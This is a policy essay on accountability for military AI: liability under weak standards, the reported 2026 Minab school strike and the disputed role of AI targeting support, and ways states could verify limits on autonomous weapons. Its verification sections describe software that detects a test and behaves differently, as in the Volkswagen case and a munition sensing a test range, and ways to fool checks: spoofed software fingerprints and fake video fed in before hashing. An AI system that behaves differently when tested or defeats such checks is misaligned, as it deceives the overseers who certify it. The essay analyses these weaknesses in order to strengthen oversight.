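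A weak standard can protect suppliers and the officials who wrote it, leaving a victim's family with nobody to sue. Suppose a ministry's standard allows a munition to wrongly attack 2 percent of harvesters, and the supplier delivers one that meets it. Under *Boyle*, the supplier has a defence because it followed the government's specifications. American law also protects officials' policy choices from many lawsuits, and the operator can say they followed instructions.

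The state remains responsible under international law, since it cannot use its own regulations to excuse a breach. To hold individuals responsible as well, the ministry should record who proposed the 2 percent limit, what evidence they had, who objected and who signed. Anyone who approved the limit after testers predicted dozens of deaths could then be asked to explain that decision, even if no criminal court would convict them.

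### What is established about Minab

A Tomahawk cruise missile flies to a location that people have chosen, so the Minab strike did not involve an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition. The dispute is about AI decision support, which the Geneva elements do not cover, but the ordinary law on precautions and investigations still applies.

American forces almost certainly carried out the strike. A preliminary US military inquiry pointed to them, and a UN fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion in September. The mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact" (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*, 2026) and counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The first strike on the school hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had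 moved. The mission reported 157 deaths, while some earlier accounts put the toll at 175.

The school building had once belonged to the base. According to Kumar, satellite images show that a wall was built between the two in 2016. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the walled-off school and what looks like fresh paint. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

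Accounts differ on why American forces chose the building. The New York Times reported that officers at US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not sufficiently verified it. Both accounts could be true if officers wanted to hit a commander and an old database entry listed the building as military.

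### What people report and deny about the AI

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. The system combines intelligence and strike planning in one program. This account establishes the system's role in the campaign, but not what it did in relation to this building.

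The most serious allegations come from unnamed officials. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, which found that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated alerts in the target-development platform telling them to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military also missed a note saying that the building was a school, according to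 The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Others reject the idea that AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attributed the error to people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). EconoTimes reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but does not present this as a finding of the inquiry. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war had largely performed as programmed.

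These denials do not rule out that the software contributed. A program that accurately displays an old database entry may meet its specification and still mislead the officer who reads it. Just Security warned that such a program could give an outdated label "a false aura of analytical confidence". But if CNN's sources are right, the platform did warn its users, which would shift much of the blame to whoever decided that the alerts could wait.

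### An inquiry without a public report

On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran for the school strike. The first two stages of the military's damage assessment had already indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Military leaders had still not ordered the standard third stage, a review of the intelligence, when CNN reported this in July. A general outside the chain of command was leading a separate fact-finding inquiry, and members of Congress demanded its findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

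In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the Minab school report to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

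The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A criminal court would require a higher standard of proof. The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and treated recklessness as enough for wilfulness, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have argued its case more convincingly. Just Security had earlier doubted that an outdated database entry could support a war-crimes conviction if nobody in the chain knew about the school. Proof that a particular officer had read and overridden an alert about old data would weaken that defence, but it would not establish that the officer knew about the school.

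The case against the state is the strongest, because it does not depend on finding that officer. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the preliminary findings already showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A case against a commander would need evidence about who allowed staff to skip the checks, and one against the analysts would depend on what they saw and how long they had. A case against Palantir looks weak unless Maven failed to show the age of the data or to take the note into account.

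The UN investigators interviewed 73 people and examined videos, satellite images and weapon fragments. This kind of evidence can show what hit the school, but answering the remaining questions depends mostly on American records.

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The full history of the building's entry in the DIA database, including the note | When did anyone learn of the school, and why did the military label remain? |
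| The dates of the images in the target file | Did anyone compare new images with old ones? |
| The intelligence about the Iranian commander | Did it exist, how old was it, and who checked it? |
| Maven's version, inputs and outputs for this target | Did the software propose the building, rank it, or only display a target people had already chosen? |
| The log of re-verification alerts | Who saw them, who dismissed them, and on whose orders? |
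| The list of protected sites in force that morning | Was the school on it, and did anyone check? |
| The approvals, with names, times and legal advice | How long did each reviewer have, and what did they see? |
| Launch times and damage reports between the strikes | Could anyone have cancelled the second missile? |

Even the supplier of an AI model may not have these answers. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

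The Pentagon has good reason to keep some of this secret, including the source of any intelligence about the Iranian commander. It would be harder to justify withholding the date of the newest photograph in the file or the number of alerts that staff dismissed. Congressional committees could examine the classified records and publish those two facts without exposing a source.

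## Showing other states that standards are met

A foreign government has even less access to a defence ministry's records than that country's own legislature does. Yet it needs some evidence that standards are met, because a state that limits its own weapons will worry that a rival is secretly ignoring the same limits. Governments can reassure one another about autonomous weapons in several ways, but all of them are easy to evade or hard to set up.

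### Why outsiders can't see autonomy

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argues that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be easy to verify, because an inspector can tell a crewed aircraft from an uncrewed one by looking for a seat. A treaty that allows armed drones but requires a person to choose each target would be much harder to verify, since an army might make a drone fully autonomous by "throwing a (software) switch".

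Suppose inspectors examine two of the hypothetical tank-hunting munitions. Both have the same camera, processor, warhead and radio, but only one waits for an operator's approval before each attack. If a munition had no radio, inspectors would know that it couldn't receive approval. However, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) notes that a working link doesn't prove that a weapon can't act without it.

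Inspectors could ask for a weapon's source code, but few states would hand it over. Even clearly written software is hard to interpret, and a state could deliberately obscure its code. The findings would also go out of date quickly, because the army could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

Test results would be better evidence of how the munition behaves, but ministries keep them secret, partly because they would show an enemy how to defeat it. Gubrud and Altmann expected that states would struggle to hide the large trials that powerful autonomous weapons need. Their argument was more convincing in 2013 than it is now, because a ministry can now run most of its trials in simulation. Satellite photographs of 50 drones over a test range also won't show whether anyone is controlling them.

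### Published policies and exchanges of practice

The easiest way for a state to reassure others is to publish its policy. A foreign official can learn from US Directive 3000.09 who must approve an autonomous weapon and which weapons are exempt. Journalists and legislators can also compare a published policy with the ministry's conduct. But a ministry can keep its waivers secret, and a policy can be too vague to reveal much. Gubrud and Altmann complained that the 2012 version of the directive relied on operators "selecting" targets without making clear what that required. An operator who just said "go" when only one group of possible targets was on the screen might have counted as selecting them.

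Governments can also explain to one another how they apply their policies. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS encouraged them to share their practices on legal reviews, within the limits of security and commercial secrecy. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, India wanted states to use the expert group to discuss how they are implementing the guiding principles and the new elements at home. The United States said that exchanges would also keep negotiators up to date with what armed forces do.

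States already share some information about how they review weapons. At a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, government experts spent the first day presenting their national review practices. States have a financial reason to attend such meetings. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015), Boulanin argued that reviewing autonomous weapons takes a lot of money and technical skill, and that states could reduce the cost of testing by working together.

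A government's presentation on its weapons reviews gives its own account of the process, and can leave out cases such as a weapon that a minister approved over lawyers' objections. Some governments may not want to share anything. *Red Flags of Automating Violence* (Acheson, 2024), a campaigner's account of that year's talks, reports that Russia's delegates said states need not publish their reviews or share them with anyone.

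Organisers could learn more by giving reviewers from several countries the same file on an invented weapon, including test results, and comparing their decisions. Nobody would have to disclose a real weapon, and a reviewer who approved a munition that mistakes one harvester in 20 for a tank would have to justify that decision. However, a government could still send its strictest lawyer to the exercise and ignore that lawyer's advice about its own weapons.

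### Brazil's proposal for a shared vocabulary

Exchanges between governments are of little use if each means something different by "control" or "autonomous". Brazil has proposed using IEEE 7007, the standard that formally defines ethical terms for robots, as a building block for confidence-building measures. It presented the idea in March 2024, according to UNODA, and returned to it in a 2025 working paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

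Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez (2025) make the case for such a vocabulary in *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*. Edson Prestes chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it. One of their examples is a ban on AI systems that behave in a certain way. If the ban covers only explicitly programmed behaviour, it will miss behaviour that emerges when many simple machines interact, as can happen in a drone swarm.

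In IEEE 7007, an "agent" applies a "plan", which consists of one or more "actions" and must satisfy "norms". A government could describe the tank-hunting munition in these terms. The drone is the agent, its plan is to search the square and attack listed tanks, and one norm is that it never leaves the square. Another government might describe the same munition with the commander as the agent and the drone as a tool. The two governments would then know that they disagreed about who was acting, which might take days to discover in ordinary diplomatic language. Computers can also process the definitions, so software could flag a declaration that lists no one as responsible for a task.

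Prestes and colleagues acknowledge that the standard contains a fairly small set of general terms and that military AI needs more. They have sketched one extension that links each military task to its goals, its legal requirements, the level of command and the agents responsible for the outcome. Governments would find it harder to agree on those terms than on "plan" or "action", since they sometimes choose vague words on purpose. A shared vocabulary also doesn't stop a ministry from lying, for example by describing its munition in correct IEEE terms but leaving out the mode in which it attacks without approval.

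### Joint trials and outside certificates

Allies can watch a weapon work by testing it together. A visiting team could bring its own vehicles, put netting over some of them and count how often the weapon attacks the wrong target. This is much better evidence than a presentation, but the host can still arrange the trial to suit the weapon. It can schedule the trial for clear weather, or switch off functions that it reserves for war, as armed forces routinely do with radar and radio. Joint trials also exclude rivals, who have the most reason to be suspicious.

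An independent certifier could examine the secret data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the result and the conditions it covers. The supplier could respond by choosing a lenient certifier, submitting an unusually good sample, or changing the software afterwards. The certificate could include a digital fingerprint of the approved software to guard against later changes. Inspectors would need a trustworthy way to read the fingerprint of the software on a real munition, because altered software could be written to report the approved fingerprint.

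Software can also pass a test by behaving differently than it does in normal use. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test and turn up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American university researchers exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment. A munition could detect a test range in much the same way, from its position or the absence of jamming.

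A state cannot readily obtain a rival's munition for testing, but it can examine one it has captured. Ukrainian military intelligence has taken apart Russian V2U drones and published lists of their components, including the computer that runs the AI. Such an examination can show what a weapon is able to do, but usually not whether a person approved a particular attack.

### Contracts and export licences

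A buyer can make access to evidence a condition of the sale. The contract might require raw test results, new tests after each update, and permission for the buyer's experts to watch those tests. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can withhold payment, which is a stronger penalty than any in the Geneva elements. However, only the buyer sees the results, and it has reasons not to publish a weakness in a weapon it has just bought.

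Export licences give the selling state some influence over how others use its weapons. That state could license a munition only for use against vehicles, forbid the buyer to retrain the software, and require reports of mistaken attacks. Switzerland and Germany already send officials abroad in some cases to check that a buyer still has the weapons it bought. For an autonomous weapon, officials would also have to check the software version, because a munition with the right serial number may no longer have the licensed target list.

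The easiest way to get around an export licence is to split the product. A company exports a drone that needs an operator, and the buyer later downloads a program from another supplier that lets the drone attack without one. Exporting countries also compete, so one that insists on strict conditions may lose orders to one that doesn't. To prevent this, they would need to agree on the same conditions, which would raise the same difficulties as the Geneva talks. Prestes and colleagues add that trade suffers if the exporting and importing countries define AI systems differently, since a product may be regulated in only one of them.

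### Sealed records of each attack

To avoid the software problem, Gubrud and Altmann proposed that a state should have to show, after a disputed attack, that a person had ordered it, rather than prove that its weapons could not act alone. Their treaty would ban autonomous attacks, with a narrow exception for supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells, so the tank-hunting munition would be illegal. Remotely operated weapons would remain legal if states registered them with a treaty organisation and fitted them with recording devices.

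The system would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator sees, every command, and a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be stored in physical keys, without which the weapon will not work.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the last stretch of this data becomes the primary record. The state keeps it.
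3. A device at the console stores the time of the order and a "hash" of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes a single bit. The physicists call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software are public. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".
4. The console sends the identifier by radio to another glass box on the weapon. That box detects the shot and stores its time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data.
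5. Inspectors visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the identifiers into the treaty organisation's archive.

The archive would be tiny. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte identifier however long the record is. With another eight bytes for the time of each attack, an archive covering 100,000 attacks would take up 4 megabytes, about as much as one phone photo.

Suppose a neighbouring country alleges that a drone attacked a bus by itself. The treaty organisation asks for the record, computes its hash and compares it with the archived hash. If the two match, nobody has altered the record since the attack. The inspectors then compare the times of the order and the shot. An order at 14:03:07 and a shot at 14:03:09 are consistent with human control. If the shot came at 14:03:05, the order was too late to have caused it.

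In 2014 diplomats in Geneva began to ask whether anyone could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud, writing with Altmann, replied that it might be impractical to verify the absence of autonomy but quite possible to verify human control. He also suggested a quota of random checks, without which a state would have to worry only about attacks that left witnesses.

The hash proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it was accurate to begin with. An operator who presses the button whenever the machine suggests a target would still produce a flawless record. Gubrud and Altmann tried to rule this out by requiring the commander to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands can't show what they relied on. A dishonest army could also feed fake video into the console, as long as it did so before the box stored the hash. This was difficult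 in 2013 but is easier now that AI can generate convincing video.

Two other faults look repairable. The physicists wanted states to be able to reveal only selected details, but inspectors need the complete record to check its single hash. The console could instead hash each part separately and then hash the list of hashes, a well-established method called a Merkle tree. The physicists also expected that anyone who stole the archive would find only gibberish, but the recorded times would show how many attacks an army made and when, so the boxes could encrypt the times too.

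The war in Ukraine has exposed a bigger problem with the design, which depends on a radio link and on recovering the weapon's data. If jamming cuts the link, the identifier may never reach the weapon. A lawful attack would then look like an illegal one, and an army that had broken the rules could blame the jamming. Many drones also destroy themselves and their glass box when they hit the target, and Ukraine uses far more drones than any inspectorate could check.

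An army could seal the record of an attack at the console or the launch site. For weapons that attack without approval, which the Geneva elements don't ban, the record could include the search area, the deadline, the target list, the commander's name and the software's hash. If such a weapon later destroyed a harvester, investigators could check which limits the commander had set. No treaty has adopted a scheme like this. Utrecht University's proposed sentence on operational logs came closest, but the version in the United Nations transcript doesn't include an outside seal.

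Some researchers would rather limit features that inspectors can see. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested this among other options in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). For example, a treaty could restrict the size or range of uncrewed weapons, regardless of their software. Such limits are easier to check, but they would also apply to drones that a person controls throughout.

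### What inspections achieved for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors. Members declare their stocks and certain factories, which the inspectors visit. They verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of it in the United States in July 2023. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for more than a decade.

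Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stocks it declared, but the inspectorate's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining. Even so, the inspectors removed most of the world's known stocks and could publicly name a state that used weapons it had hidden.

Autonomous weapons resemble biological weapons more closely than chemical ones, because the same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. A fermenter can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and a drone can switch purposes even faster. By contrast, an inspector who samples a sealed drum of chemicals can expect it to hold the same substance a week later.

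Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic about rules without inspectors. They note that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, which has no compliance measures. But armies give up little by obeying it, because they have many other ways to disable an enemy. An autonomous drone that can hit its target despite jamming is far more tempting than a blinding laser. Gubrud and Altmann also point to the mine ban, where an independent monitor published by campaigners has become the de facto verification mechanism. Mines are easier to monitor because they leave physical evidence of a violation, whereas the wreck of an autonomous drone may look just like that of a piloted one.

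### National checks or international ones

Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control, which would leave nothing for an outsider to check. At the September meeting, India gave a more sympathetic reason for caution, pointing out that states "inhabit different security realities". A country that expects an invasion has more to lose from a leaked test report than one with friendly neighbours. States also have reason to fear spying. In 1999, American officials told newspapers that US spies had worked undercover among the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq.

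A government can support exchanges without committing to a treaty. Australia has organised the best-known meetings on legal reviews, but according to Stop Killer Robots (2024), it opposed negotiating a binding instrument in its 2024 submission to the UN.

Austria and New Zealand, which want a binding treaty, see common rules as a way to protect compliance with the law. According to the United Nations transcript, the Philippines objected to leaving the subject mainly to the great military powers. This is also a good argument for international checks, because large powers can watch their rivals with satellites and spies, while a small state has to rely on what its neighbour tells it. None of the three asked for inspectors, though, and the states that oppose a treaty would probably resist inspections even more.

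Opponents of inspections are right that nobody can certify from outside that a munition's software will always wait for a person. Sealed records are much less demanding, since a state discloses only hashes and times until someone makes a serious allegation. An army could start without a treaty by depositing its hashes with a neutral archive, and doing so would be in its own interest because the records would help it disprove false accusations. If US Central Command had done this with its target files and alert logs before the Minab strike, investigators could be sure that nobody had edited them since, although the Pentagon would still have to agree to open them.
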